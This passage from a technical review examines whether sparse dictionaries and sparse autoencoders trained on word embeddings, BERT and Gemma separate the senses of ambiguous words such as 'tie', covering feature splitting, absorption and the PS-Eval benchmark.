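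Native speakers judged about 12,000 pairs of a word and a candidate sense in each language. The scores here are F-scores that give precision more weight than recall. A simple baseline, the average similarity between the word and the translated members of each sense, scored 60.6 for French and 54.5 for Russian. Richer descriptions of the senses, without any atoms, raised these scores to 66.2 and 64.5. Adding the atoms and their word groups raised them further to 68.4 and 65.2, so most of the improvement came from WordNet's own information about each sense.

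### Definitions for single dimensions

In *xSense*, Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018) tried to map a word in a sentence to one sparse dimension and then generate a written definition from it. Their sparse autoencoder, trained on word2vec vectors, is an early relative of the SAEs that researchers now use on language models. For each word, the system takes the five most active dimensions and compares each with a vector for the sentence, after a learned linear transformation. It turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the five directions. A recurrent neural network then writes the definition from that sum.

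Some examples look convincing. For "band" in a sentence about a singer, the system chose a dimension near "punk" and "hiphop", and for a band of electrical wire it chose one near "inductor" and "chipset". In other cases the definition and the dimension disagree. For "tie" in the sense of tying knots, the system wrote the correct definition but chose a dimension near "unbeaten", "tiebreaker" and "victor". For "bass" in a sentence about fishing, it chose a more fitting dimension, near "yacht" and "vessel", but its definition described a bass guitar. Chang and colleagues present "bow" as a sign of respect as a success, but the words nearest to its dimension are "palanquin", "casket" and "limousine".

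A correct definition does not prove that the system found a dimension for the sense, because in most versions the network that writes the definition also receives the word's whole vector, the sentence vector or both, and relies heavily on them. On the larger of the two test sets with familiar words, the version that used only the weighted sum of sparse directions scored 14.8 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the dictionary's wording. Adding the word's vector raised the score to 33.6, and a version with both the word's vector and the sentence vector reached 40.0.

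Three people also ranked definitions from four systems for 200 examples. They put one of the best xSense versions first 34.0% of the time, compared with 30.8% for a system that ignores the sentence and always writes the same definition for a word. The gap was wider for words with at least three senses in the sample (43.3% to 28.4%), but those percentages come from about 60 first-place votes.

### Factors for meaning, grammar and mattresses

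In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used 1,000 "word factors", half as many entries as Arora and colleagues, and set no fixed limit on how many factors a word could use. The weights could not be negative, and a penalty on their sum kept the number of factors per word low. They named each factor after the common words that used it with a large weight. The factors they could not interpret made up less than 10% of the total.

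In GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, the main factors of "apple" were technology, fruit, dessert and organism. The technology factor clearly separates the company from the food. "Apple" shares its fruit factor with "pears" and "oranges", and its technology factor with "iphone" and "android", which is how Arora and colleagues wanted words to share atoms. The dessert and organism factors are harder to count as senses, since an apple in a dessert is still the fruit. Many factors are unrelated to ambiguity. For example, "won" has a factor for the past tense as well as factors for matches and awards.

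Zhang and colleagues also compared vectors trained on different texts. The vector of "king" had a bedding factor when trained on Common Crawl, which includes advertisements for king-size mattresses, but not when trained on Wikipedia. In Wikipedia, "king" occurred on average more than 30 times as often with the top words of the royal factor as with those of the bedding factor. If these counts roughly follow how often people use the two senses, Theorem 2 would give the bedding sense only about 3% of the weight, so the factor's absence is unsurprising. A missing factor may therefore mean that the sense was too rare in the training text to affect the vector much, in which case a dictionary of any size would fail to recover it.

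These examples come from inspection, and the paper does not test the factors against labelled senses. Its quantitative test used word analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". Requiring the answer to have a higher weight on the relevant group of factors, such as the female ones, raised GloVe's accuracy from 72.7% to 78.0%. This is evidence that the factors capture gender or tense, but we can infer little from it about whether they separate the senses of "apple". Zhang and colleagues named the lack of context in static vectors as a limit of their work and proposed applying dictionary learning to contextual embeddings. Their preliminary results suggested that the method carried over to several transformers, the type of network behind BERT.

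## Tests on BERT against human part-of-speech and sense labels

With static vectors, all the atoms of "tie" are active at once. BERT gives each use of "tie" its own vector, so a dictionary trained on those vectors can have different atoms active for different senses. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing the active atoms with human labels for each use. The main tests on BERT appeared in the early 2020s and used either part-of-speech tags or WordNet senses. BERT is small by current standards, so these studies now matter mostly for what their designs can show.

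### Senses in BERT's vectors before any dictionary

A sparse code is computed from a dense vector and can't add information to it, so it helps to know how well BERT's own vectors separate senses. Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, measured this with a nearest-neighbour classifier. They computed BERT's vector for a word in each sentence where people had labelled its sense. To label the same word in a new sentence, they copied the sense of the labelled use whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the new one. The method has no weights to train, so it can succeed only if uses with the same sense already have similar vectors.

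The classifier scored 76.1 and 78.6 out of 100 on two test sets with plenty of labelled examples. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense scored 54.8 and 59.0, and ELMo, a slightly older model that also computes a vector for each use, scored 67.6 and 70.7. When Wiedemann and colleagues plotted the uses of "bank" in two dimensions, some senses formed clearly separate clusters in BERT's vectors, but most were scattered across the plot for a third model, Flair.

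The method did much worse on a fine-grained test from 2007, scoring 59.8, compared with 48.4 for always choosing the most frequent sense and 71.4 for the best system of the time. The test had no training examples of its own, so the labelled uses came from SemCor, a collection of texts with WordNet senses marked by hand. SemCor has only about seven labelled uses per sense on average, so the nearest one may be a sentence with a similar topic or structure in which the word means something else. BERT's vectors contain a good deal of information about senses, but it is mixed with information about the rest of the sentence. A sparse dictionary might be able to separate the two.

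### One dictionary for twelve layers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, trained a single dictionary on vectors from all 12 layers of BERT-base. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so they expected a direction that appears early to persist in later layers. Sharing the dictionary also makes it easier to follow the same entry from layer to layer. They called the entries "transformer factors", after the word factors that Zhang and colleagues had found in static vectors.

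Yun and colleagues used the classical sparse coding described earlier, with non-negative weights and a penalty on their sum. They gave frequent words less influence when updating the dictionary so that "the" and "a" would not dominate it. They then averaged each factor's 1,000 largest activations at each layer to see where in the network the factor matters. Factors whose average peaked in the early layers usually responded to a particular word. Many that peaked later responded to patterns across a phrase or sentence, such as a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets, or the opening of a biography.

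Yun and colleagues' main example for word senses is factor 30, which responds to "left". At layer 0, the bottom of the network, its strongest activations included uses of "left" in references to a man who "left his family", a left hand, the left wing of a political party and a left halfback. At layer 2, most came from forms of the verb "leave", though one came from "lefty". By layer 4, they report, the top 1,000 activations all came from uses of "left" in the sense of leaving.

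They then tested the factor on the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. They divided the sentences containing "left" by whether the word is a verb. At layer 0, the factor's average activation did not differ between the two groups. A gap appeared at layer 2 and widened at layer 4, where a single cut-off on the activation separated the groups almost completely.

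To put a number on this, they fitted a logistic regression to the layer 4 activations. With only one input a, the model is

Pr(verb) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wa + b)))

where w and b are constants fitted to the labels. The result amounts to a cut-off, since the model predicts "verb" whenever a is above −b/w. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted verbs that really are verbs) with recall (the share of real verbs that it finds). Factor 30 alone had an F1 of 96.5. A version of BERT fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging had 96.3, and an older tagger based on a perceptron had 94.1.

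### How much the "left" result proves

It is striking that a single dictionary entry separates two kinds of "left" this well, and no study of static vectors could have shown it. Yun and colleagues also wrote that the factor was better than the two taggers, which is harder to defend. The factor leads the BERT tagger by 0.2 points, the paper gives no margin of error, and the tagger had slightly higher precision. The comparison also favours the factor, because the regression's cut-off was fitted to "left" itself, while the taggers had learned to tag words in general. The paper describes no separate test sentences, although a model with two constants has little room to overfit. It is fairer to say that the factor does about as well as a trained tagger on this word.

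The labels are a bigger limitation, because they record whether "left" is a verb, not what it means. For this word, the part of speech does match a difference in meaning, since the direction and the past tense of "leave" are unrelated. But within the verb, the factor seems to cover uses that dictionaries usually list as separate senses. The 15 examples that Yun and colleagues print for layer 4 are mostly about people departing, but they also include a man who "left everything to his son", a government that left thousands unemployed and a story that its author had left unfinished. Among the non-verb uses, the test pools the left hand with the political left, so it can't show whether any factor separates those two senses.

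The factor may also depend on grammar more than on meaning. After "had", "left" is almost certainly a verb, whatever the sentence is about. A better test would use a word whose senses share a part of speech, such as the noun "bank" or "tie", because a factor could not separate those senses by part of speech.

"Left" is also the only word that Yun and colleagues tested in this way, and some of their other factors for single words look less consistent. They describe factor 33 as the noun "light", in the sense of what makes things visible, and state that all its top activations have that sense, but their own examples include a light-brown Volkswagen and a light-industrial building. They label factor 16 as "park" used as a name. Most of its examples are names, such as the band Linkin Park and the surname Park, but others are ordinary nouns, such as a theme park and a park with "legendary caves".

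Factor 47 is closer to what Arora and colleagues hoped their atoms would be. It responds to vegetation, and its top examples include both "tree" and "plant", so two related words share a factor. None of the examples uses "plant" to mean a factory. This is encouraging, but the list only shows where the factor is most active. If sentences about factories activated it at half strength, they would not appear. The Brown corpus test on "left" is stronger evidence than these lists, mainly because it includes every use of the word.

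Yun and colleagues ran one controlled experiment on what activates a factor, but they tested factor 35, which responds to strings of adjectives rather than to a word sense. One example is a review that calls an album "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". Replacing the adjectives with similar ones barely changed the factor's activation (9.5 to 9.2), negative adjectives lowered it to 8.2, and an unrelated sentence gave zero. Someone could test factor 30 the same way by changing what "left" means while keeping the grammar of the sentence fixed. That experiment would show what activates the factor, but not whether BERT uses it.

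### Linking 3,000 coordinates to WordNet senses

Gábor Berend's *Sparsity Makes Sense* (2020) used sense labels rather than part-of-speech labels and covered a whole vocabulary rather than one word. Berend learned a dictionary from BERT's vectors, used labelled text to find which entries tend to be active with which senses, and used those associations to label new text. His *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (2023) applied the same procedure with the same settings and compared it with a method that uses the dense vectors directly.

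The dictionary has 3,000 entries, about three times as many as BERT-large has dimensions, and the weights cannot be negative. Each use of a word becomes a list α of 3,000 numbers, most of them zero, which Berend calls coordinates. Learning the dictionary requires no labels. They come in at the next step, when the method goes through the labelled text and counts how often each sense s occurs together with each active coordinate j. It turns the counts into pointwise mutual information, the measure that Arora and colleagues used in their 2016 derivation:

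Φₛⱼ = log( p(s, j) / (p(s) p(j)) )

The value is positive if the coordinate is active more often with this sense than it is in general, and negative if it is active less often. To classify a new use, the method adds up the values for the active coordinates, each multiplied by its weight, and picks the sense with the highest total:

score(s) = Σⱼ Φₛⱼ αⱼ

Suppose that one coordinate is active for 2% of all labelled words, but for 40% of the uses of "tie" that mean a drawn match and 1% of those that mean neckwear. The ratios are 20 and 0.5, and their natural logarithms are about 3.0 and −0.7. If this coordinate has a weight of 0.5 in a new sentence, it adds 1.5 to the score for the match and subtracts 0.35 from the score for neckwear. Every other active coordinate makes its own contribution, and several weak ones can outvote a strong one. (Berend uses weighted counts, which the example leaves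 out.)

In the 2020 paper, the method had an F-score of 78.8 on five standard English test sets combined. This F-score is the percentage of correct answers when a system answers every item, as most now do. The later paper gives English results for the last four layers of BERT-large and of the multilingual model XLM-R.

| Model and type of vector | Layer 21 | Layer 22 | Layer 23 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
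| BERT, dense | 74.4 | 74.9 | 74.5 | 73.6 |
| BERT, sparse | 77.5 | 77.6 | 77.9 | 76.2 |
| XLM-R, dense | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| XLM-R, sparse | 74.5 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 70.1 |

The sparse version scores higher at every layer, by about 3 points for BERT and by 5 to 7 for XLM-R. Since the sparse code adds no information, it must put the existing information in a form that a simple classifier can use more easily.

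It is less certain that sparsity itself causes the improvement, because the two versions also classify differently. The dense version averages the vectors of all labelled uses of each sense and picks the sense with the nearest average, while the sparse version adds up mutual information. The sparse version's rule doesn't work on dense vectors, because it counts when a coordinate is active and dense coordinates are almost never exactly zero. But the nearest-average rule could be applied to the sparse codes, which would show how much of the 3 points comes from the dictionary and how much from the scoring rule.

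### The same dictionary in 17 other languages

Berend then asked whether a dictionary and a set of sense associations learned from English would work on other languages, for which labelled text is scarce. He used a separate language model for each language or, in a few cases, for a small group of languages. From translated sentence pairs, he extracted pairs of words that translate each other, such as "Glas" and "glass". He then computed a rotation W, or strictly a matrix that preserves lengths and angles, to bring the vectors of the foreign words as close as possible to those of their English translations. After the rotation, he could write a Hungarian word's vector as a sum of English dictionary entries and score it with the English associations.

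The average F-score over 17 languages was 62.0 for dense XLM-R vectors with no rotation and 68.5 for sparse codes from the language-specific models. About 5 points of the improvement came from replacing XLM-R with the language-specific models, and the other 1.5 came from using sparse codes. The sparse version scored higher than the dense one in 16 of the 17 languages and equalled it in Danish.

The experiment shows that the associations between coordinates and senses still hold after translation, which is useful in practice, but it can't rule out that some of the entries stand for word forms. The rotation is designed to put each foreign word where its English translation would be, so a coordinate for the English word form "glass" could also be active on the Hungarian translation.

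### Word sense disambiguation since then

A score of 78.8 was close to the best available in 2020. According to Philippov and colleagues, specialised systems then stayed between about 79 and 83 for years, and general-purpose models caught up with them only in 2025. That year, Meconi and colleagues reported scores of 83.2 for GPT-4o and 83.0 for ConSeC, a specialised system from 2021. On a random sample of 400 items from the same benchmark, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert scored 91.25. By 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 95.6 on corrected labels, while the four specialised systems tested scored between 79.7 and 85.2.

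Much of that apparent progress comes from correcting the labels. The same GPT-5.5 answers would have scored 85.4 instead of 95.6 against the original labels of the standard test sets. The correction raised the scores of three of the specialised systems by only 3 to 4 points and slightly lowered the fourth's. The score of 78.8 is therefore an uncertain measure of how much sense information BERT contains. The label errors matter less for the comparison between dense and sparse codes, because both were scored against the same labels.

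The labelling errors also affect training. Philippov and colleagues used current models to relabel SemCor, then retrained three older systems on it without changing their design. The systems' scores rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. SemCor is also a main source of Berend's counts, so some of his associations between coordinates and senses probably rest on wrong labels, and correcting those labels might well improve them.

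All of these scores come from choosing a sense from a given list. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) gave models sentences containing the same word and asked them to assign a sense to each, with no definitions to choose from. It concluded that this task remains unsolved. The texts include those of SemEval-2010, the shared task on which Arora and colleagues had tested their atoms. Another weakness is rare senses, where Roberto Navigli points to persistent failures in a recent overview cited in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026).

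The same manual separates tests of a model's output from tests of how its internal vectors are organised. GPT-5.5's score of 95.6 comes from a test of output. Berend's scores are closer to the second kind because they depend on BERT's vectors and a simple sum, but they measure the code as a whole.

### Information in a code and one entry per sense

A classifier that adds up many coordinates can succeed even if no coordinate matches a sense. Suppose 101 coordinates are each active in 60% of the uses of "tie" for neckwear and 40% of its uses for a drawn match, independently of the others. Guessing the sense from any one coordinate would be right 60% of the time, but guessing "neckwear" whenever more than half are active would be right about 98% of the time. We cannot tell from Berend's F-scores whether a single coordinate separates the senses or many weak ones do so together.

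His dictionary has 3,000 coordinates, too few for each sense to have its own. SemCor contains 33,732 senses by Wiedemann and colleagues' count, more than 11 per coordinate. Senses could still share coordinates. One coordinate for clothing and one for sports results would be enough to separate two senses of "tie", and both could serve hundreds of other words, as Arora and colleagues' atoms do.

An earlier experiment with ELMo partly shows how sense information can be spread across a code. In *Sparse associative memory based on contextual code learning for disambiguating word senses*, Sobroza, Kim-Dufor and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder that converts each vector into a fixed number of choices. In one version, the code has 32 groups of 32 units, with exactly one unit active in each group. Two codes can therefore differ in any number of groups, from none to all 32.

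Sobroza and colleagues compared the codes for three sentences containing "rock". The codes for two sentences about quarried stone differed from each other in 16 groups, and from the code for a sentence about a Colombian rock band in 25 or 26. The codes clearly reflect the difference in sense, but two uses of the same sense still differed in half of the groups. Three sentences are very few, and both sentences about stone mention sand, so part of their similarity may come from the topic. As a classifier, the method reached an F1 of 73.4 with its largest code, against 69.0 for dense ELMo vectors. Like Berend's comparison, this one changed the classifier along with the code, because it looked up senses in an associative memory, a network that stores patterns and completes partial ones.

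Berend cites the work on transformer factors as a demonstration that sparse representations can align with word senses. That work doesn't support the claim, because Yun and colleagues tested a single dictionary entry against a verb tag for one word and had no sense labels. Berend's own results don't supply the missing evidence, since he had sense labels for thousands of words but never scored an entry by itself. Testing single entries against sense labels would take little more than the data he already had. For each ambiguous word, one would choose the entry that best separates its senses in half of the labelled uses, then measure how well it does on the other half and how far it falls short of all 3,000 entries together.

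## What a sparsity penalty rewards when one word has two senses

An SAE will learn separate features for the two senses of "tie" only if they let it reconstruct the model's vectors with a low sparsity penalty. A worked example shows that two quite different dictionaries can both be good solutions.

### Two codes for the same word

Suppose that the vector a language model computes for "tie" has two parts at right angles. One part, of length 3, records only that the word is "tie". The other, of length 1, records the sense. Let f be the direction for the word form, s₁ the direction for neckwear and s₂ the direction for a drawn match, all of length one and at right angles to one another. Then

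x₁ = 3f + s₁ (neckwear)

x₂ = 3f + s₂ (drawn match)

The lengths are invented for illustration. Because the form part is much longer, the two vectors are close together, with a cosine of 0.9.

Code A has a feature for the word form and a feature for each sense. Code B has one feature for "tie" as neckwear, which points along x₁, and another for "tie" as a drawn match, which points along x₂.

| | Code A | Code B |
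|---|---|---|
| Active features per use | 2 | 1 |
| L1 norm of the activations | 3 + 1 = 4 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Top feature for the two senses | the same | different |
| Features for 10,000 such words | 10,500 | 20,000 |

Both codes reconstruct the vectors exactly, but the L1 penalty favours code B for any positive lengths p and q, because p + q is greater than √(p² + q²). A TopK SAE with K = 1 would also favour code B, since code A would have to drop the sense part.

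Code B needs an encoder that detects a combination, and a single hidden unit can do it. The unit for neckwear could compute

a = ReLU( √10 (f·x/3 + s₁·x − 1) )

For x₁ the bracket is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the activation is √10. For the drawn match the bracket is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. For "jacket" it is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, if that word has its own form direction and the same clothing direction s₁. The feature is therefore active only when the word is "tie" and the sense is neckwear.

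The example leaves out shrinkage: an L1 penalty pulls each activation below the value that would fit best. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason some designs replace the penalty with TopK. With shrinkage, each activation would fall by λ/2, so neither code would be exact, but code B would still have the lower loss.

Code B would pass a test that uses only the top feature and code A would fail it, although both contain the same information about the sense. Code A would also pass if its sense part were longer than its form part. Code A's neckwear feature can also fire on "jacket" and "shoe", as Arora and colleagues' clothing atom does, while code B's features fire only on "tie".

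The last row of the table concerns the size of the dictionary. Suppose that 10,000 words have two senses each. Code B needs 20,000 features. Code A needs 10,000 for the word forms, plus sense or topic features that all the words share. If 500 of those are enough, the total is 10,500. An SAE with 16,384 features has room for code A but not for code B. The 24,576 features that Minegishi and colleagues used for GPT-2 small could hold code B, with fewer than 5,000 left for everything else in the language. Code B would need almost 54,000 features to cover just two senses of every word that Mu and colleagues counted as having more than one sense in WordNet.

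Sparsity alone therefore does not determine which code an SAE learns. The penalty favours code B, a limited dictionary favours code A, and a trained SAE could well mix them. Code B needs a fixed number of extra features for each word but lowers the loss every time the word occurs, so it helps more with common words than with rare ones.

A third solution uses only one feature per word, pointing along the average of x₁ and x₂. If the senses are equally common, this leaves a squared error of 0.5 out of a squared length of 10. If one sense makes up 90% of the uses, the best single feature leaves an average squared error of only about 0.18. That feature would respond to both senses, and an SAE with few features to spare would add little error by learning it.

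### Splitting and absorption

Researchers call features like those in code B token-in-context features, because each fires on one token in one kind of context. The idea goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early study of SAEs on a one-layer transformer. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) credits the same study with first describing feature splitting, where several narrower features in a wider SAE replace a broad one. For example, "math" can split into "algebra" and "geometry", and a general "tie" feature could split into code B's pair in the same way.

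Features can also split along distinctions other than sense. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They considered this split harmless because it is easy to see what the two features have in common.

Chanin and colleagues found a more troublesome case, which they named feature absorption, in another SAE for the same model. One feature seemed to represent "starts with S" and fired on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can represent both facts with one active feature instead of two.

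To check that the model uses the absorbed part, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as the main feature usually fires, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After they subtracted the probe's direction from the feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

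Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial data, where the right answer is known. The data had four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, and the SAE had four hidden units. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did. The SAE now had one unit for "feature 0 without feature 1" and another for the sum of the two. It still recovered features 2 and 3, which remained independent.

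Every use of "tie" in the neckwear sense belongs to two broader categories, uses of the word "tie" and mentions of clothing. Code B absorbs both, but a dictionary could absorb just one. Its general "tie" feature might fire on drawn matches and knots but not on neckwear, or its clothing feature might fire on "jacket" and "shoe" but not on "tie". If the clothing feature doesn't fire on "tie", someone who looked only at activations might conclude that the model doesn't represent ties as clothing.

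The connection would still be there in the feature's direction. In the worked example, code B's neckwear feature has a cosine of about 0.32 with s₁, even though no separate clothing feature fires. Researchers can look for such parts by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues cite work that used this method to split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Arora and colleagues had similarly broken atoms down into meta-atoms.

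Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only those in which the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly replaces it. The experiments did not include word senses, but if ambiguous words behave like first letters, wider and sparser SAEs will have more features that separate the senses of one word and fewer that connect each sense to related words.

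### A dictionary with two levels

One response is to change the network so that a general feature and a specific one no longer compete. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small second SAE to each feature of an ordinary one. The second SAE runs only when its parent feature is active, and contributes at most one low-level feature. A vector for "corgi" is then represented as a "dog" feature plus a correction for the breed. The limit on the number of active features applies to the top level, so the correction uses little of that limit and the network gains less by absorbing the parent into a more specific feature.

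The equation x₁ = 3f + s₁ has the same form, with "tie" as the parent and neckwear as the correction. But clothing could equally be the parent, with "tie" as the correction. The design encourages a hierarchy without determining whether the spelling or the meaning is the parent.

Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. In a test based on first letters, the two-level SAE showed less absorption than a standard SAE, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. One of their examples resembles code A. For a token in a passage about the creator of the Smurfs, the two-level SAE used a feature for words that sound like "pay", a low-level feature for "Pey" and a separate feature for comic books. The standard SAE had features for the spelling, but none of its 32 active features represented comic books.

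Their "python" example is more relevant to word senses. It comes from a smaller experiment on Gemma's unembedding vectors, the fixed vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. In one version, "python" activated a feature shared with "Java" at 0.44, a feature for snakes at 0.17, and two spelling features, for "pi" and "py", at 0.16 and 0.13. Spelling and meaning have separate features here, and so do the programming and animal senses.

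This is good evidence that a sparse dictionary can find shared features for the senses of an ambiguous word, but it doesn't show that the dictionary can identify which sense a sentence uses. Each token has only one unembedding vector, so the features for both senses of "python" are active at once, as in a static embedding. Muchane and colleagues also picked the printed examples to show a variety of features, and the snake feature is missing from some of the SAE versions they print.

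### When theory predicts recovery and when it predicts merging

Much of the theory on whether SAEs find a model's true features assumes that the features occur independently. A word form and its senses don't occur independently, so results for nested or correlated features are more relevant.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every vector is a sparse sum of true features with nonnegative weights. In its theorem for nested features, each family has one parent and two children. The parent is active whenever either child is, and exactly one child is active at a time. A word form and its two senses fit this description well, except that families in the theorem don't share children, while many words may share a clothing sense.

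Their conclusion is more favourable to code A. If a family is common enough compared with everything the dictionary has no room for, a sufficiently good SAE that allows the right number of active features has one feature that tracks the parent and one that tracks each child. For "tie", one feature would fire on every use of the word and another on each sense. The guarantee covers only when the features fire, so their directions may still be mixtures.

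This seems to contradict the worked example, in which code B reconstructs everything with a single active feature per use. The results differ because Peng and colleagues assume that the activations of parent and child vary over a wide range of combinations, and that the child is sometimes stronger. In the example, the lengths are always 3 and 1. If the sense part were 0.5 in half the uses and 1.5 in the other half, code B's fixed directions would leave an average squared error of at least 0.22, while code A would remain exact. Ignoring shrinkage again, code B would then have the lower loss only if λ were above about 0.27. How much the strength of a sense varies between sentences in a real model therefore matters a great deal, but neither Peng and colleagues nor Chanin and colleagues measured it for words.

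Peng and colleagues tested their theory on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. The general feature for words that start with "a" became worse as the dictionary grew and narrower features took over some of its cases, then improved at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active features. Chanin and colleagues had found more absorption in wider SAEs, but they compared only two widths of the published Gemma SAEs, about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

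In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, which involves related meanings, a single feature in a dictionary of about 4,000 features fired on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. The largest dictionary had separate features for the franchise and the electrical device. They present this as an illustration rather than a systematic test. Their SAEs also decompose one vector for a whole text, not one per word, and the small SAE's feature fired on a question about Autobots that didn't contain "transform". The example supports the idea that larger dictionaries separate topics, but it is weaker evidence that they separate the uses of a single word.

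Conversely, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, asked when merging true features is the best solution. They showed that when concepts often occur together, an SAE with limited width and few active features can reduce its error by combining those concepts. Their detailed results assume that the true directions are at right angles, the SAE has no constant terms, the encoder mirrors the decoder if every feature is pure, and each feature either includes a concept fully or leaves it out.

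Under these assumptions, if an SAE has only pure features, its average squared error plus its average number of active features equals the average number of concepts present. A use of "tie" can be treated as two concepts, form and sense, each of length one because the model does not allow different lengths. Pure features can represent it exactly with two active features, or with one active feature and a squared error of 1. A merged feature can represent it exactly with only one active feature. This saving does not depend on whether the merged feature is useful to a person.

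Mencattini and colleagues also define a score for how mixed a dictionary is. For each feature, they take the largest squared cosine with any true direction and subtract it from one, then average over the features. Code B in the original example scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, where zero is perfect. Its features look nearly pure because the word form makes up 90% of their squared length, and the sense that distinguishes them makes up only 10%.

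### Different seeds, different features

If several dictionaries are about equally good, chance may decide which one training finds. A TopK SAE with K = 2 could represent "tie" without error using either code, so its loss would be the same for both as long as the dictionary had room for them. Which code it learned could then depend on the seed, the number that sets the random initial weights and other random choices in training.

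Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different seeds and obtained substantially different features. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces these features span are nevertheless similar, even between language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they fall into small groups whose spans recur across seeds. These results suggest that different seeds often divide the same information in different ways, as codes A and B do for "tie".

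Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict one-to-one match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with much less training data than feature matching required. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the random seed, but it shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence that another training run would yield the same features.

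Peng and colleagues found more agreement. About 70% of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, and between 26% and 59% had a match in an SAE trained on different texts. Common features were the most likely to persist. SAEs may therefore find senses that appear often in the training text more reliably than rare ones.

If we list the senses of "tie" by the features that fire on it in one SAE, the list partly reflects how that training run turned out. One run might have a single "tie" feature and some shared topic features, another might have a feature for each sense, and a third might separate "tie" at the start of a sentence from "tie" elsewhere. Arora and colleagues dealt with a milder form of this problem by pooling several dictionaries and merging the duplicates. A sense inventory based on SAEs would need at least as much checking, with several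 seeds and more than one width.

The usual way of matching features between dictionaries could miss the difference between a feature for a word and a feature for one of its senses. Peng and colleagues count two directions as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, a threshold they took from Paulo and Belrose. In the worked example, code A's feature for every "tie" has a cosine of 0.95 with each of code B's sense features, so it would match either one. Comparing activations would not reliably help. If the two senses are equally common and "tie" is rare in the text as a whole, the correlation between the general feature and a sense feature is about 0.71, which is also above 0.7. To find out whether a sense feature from one dictionary has reappeared in another, one would have to run sentences with labelled senses through both and compare which features fire.

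## A benchmark of sentence pairs: does the top feature change with the meaning?

Minegishi and colleagues presented PS-Eval, short for Poly-Semantic Evaluation, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. It tests an SAE on sentences whose word senses already have labels. Each of its 1,112 sentence pairs shares a word, such as "space", which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. If an SAE has features for senses, its top feature on the word should change between the two sentences when the meaning changes and stay the same otherwise. PS-Eval tests more directly than Berend's scores on BERT whether single entries match senses, because it checks only the top feature on each word, while Berend's scores used 3,000 coordinates together.

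### Pairs from dictionary examples

The pairs come from Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset by Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018). They collected example sentences from WordNet, Wiktionary and VerbNet, a database of verbs. They paired sentences that use the same word and labelled a pair "same" if their source listed both under one sense. For example, a sentence about the bed of a river and one about a bed to sleep in form a different-meaning pair. A sentence about a two-hour "window" of clear weather and one about a "window" of time for catching thieves form a same-meaning pair.

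Because WordNet distinguishes senses so finely, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed the most doubtful pairs, those whose two senses were directly linked in WordNet or belonged to the same one of its 44 broad categories. They then asked people to judge samples of pairs without seeing a list of senses. The judgements matched the labels 80% of the time for the pairs they kept and 57% for the pairs they removed. The pruning clearly helped, but a feature that tracked meaning as well as a person does would still not score 100%.

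Some of the remaining labels are debatable. In one of PS-Eval's same-meaning pairs, "space" refers to an open space in the jungle and to the space between someone's teeth. A reader could reasonably see these as different meanings, but an SAE that gave them different top features would be scored as wrong.

*WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021) shows how closely the labels follow the dictionary. Looking up the sentences among WordNet's examples, and guessing when that failed, answered 76.1% of the WiC test set correctly, compared with 72.1% for the best system at the time. This shortcut doesn't help an SAE, because SAE training uses no sense labels. But the labels record the sense under which a dictionary lists each sentence, which is not quite the same as how people understand it.

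### From a pair of sentences to a score

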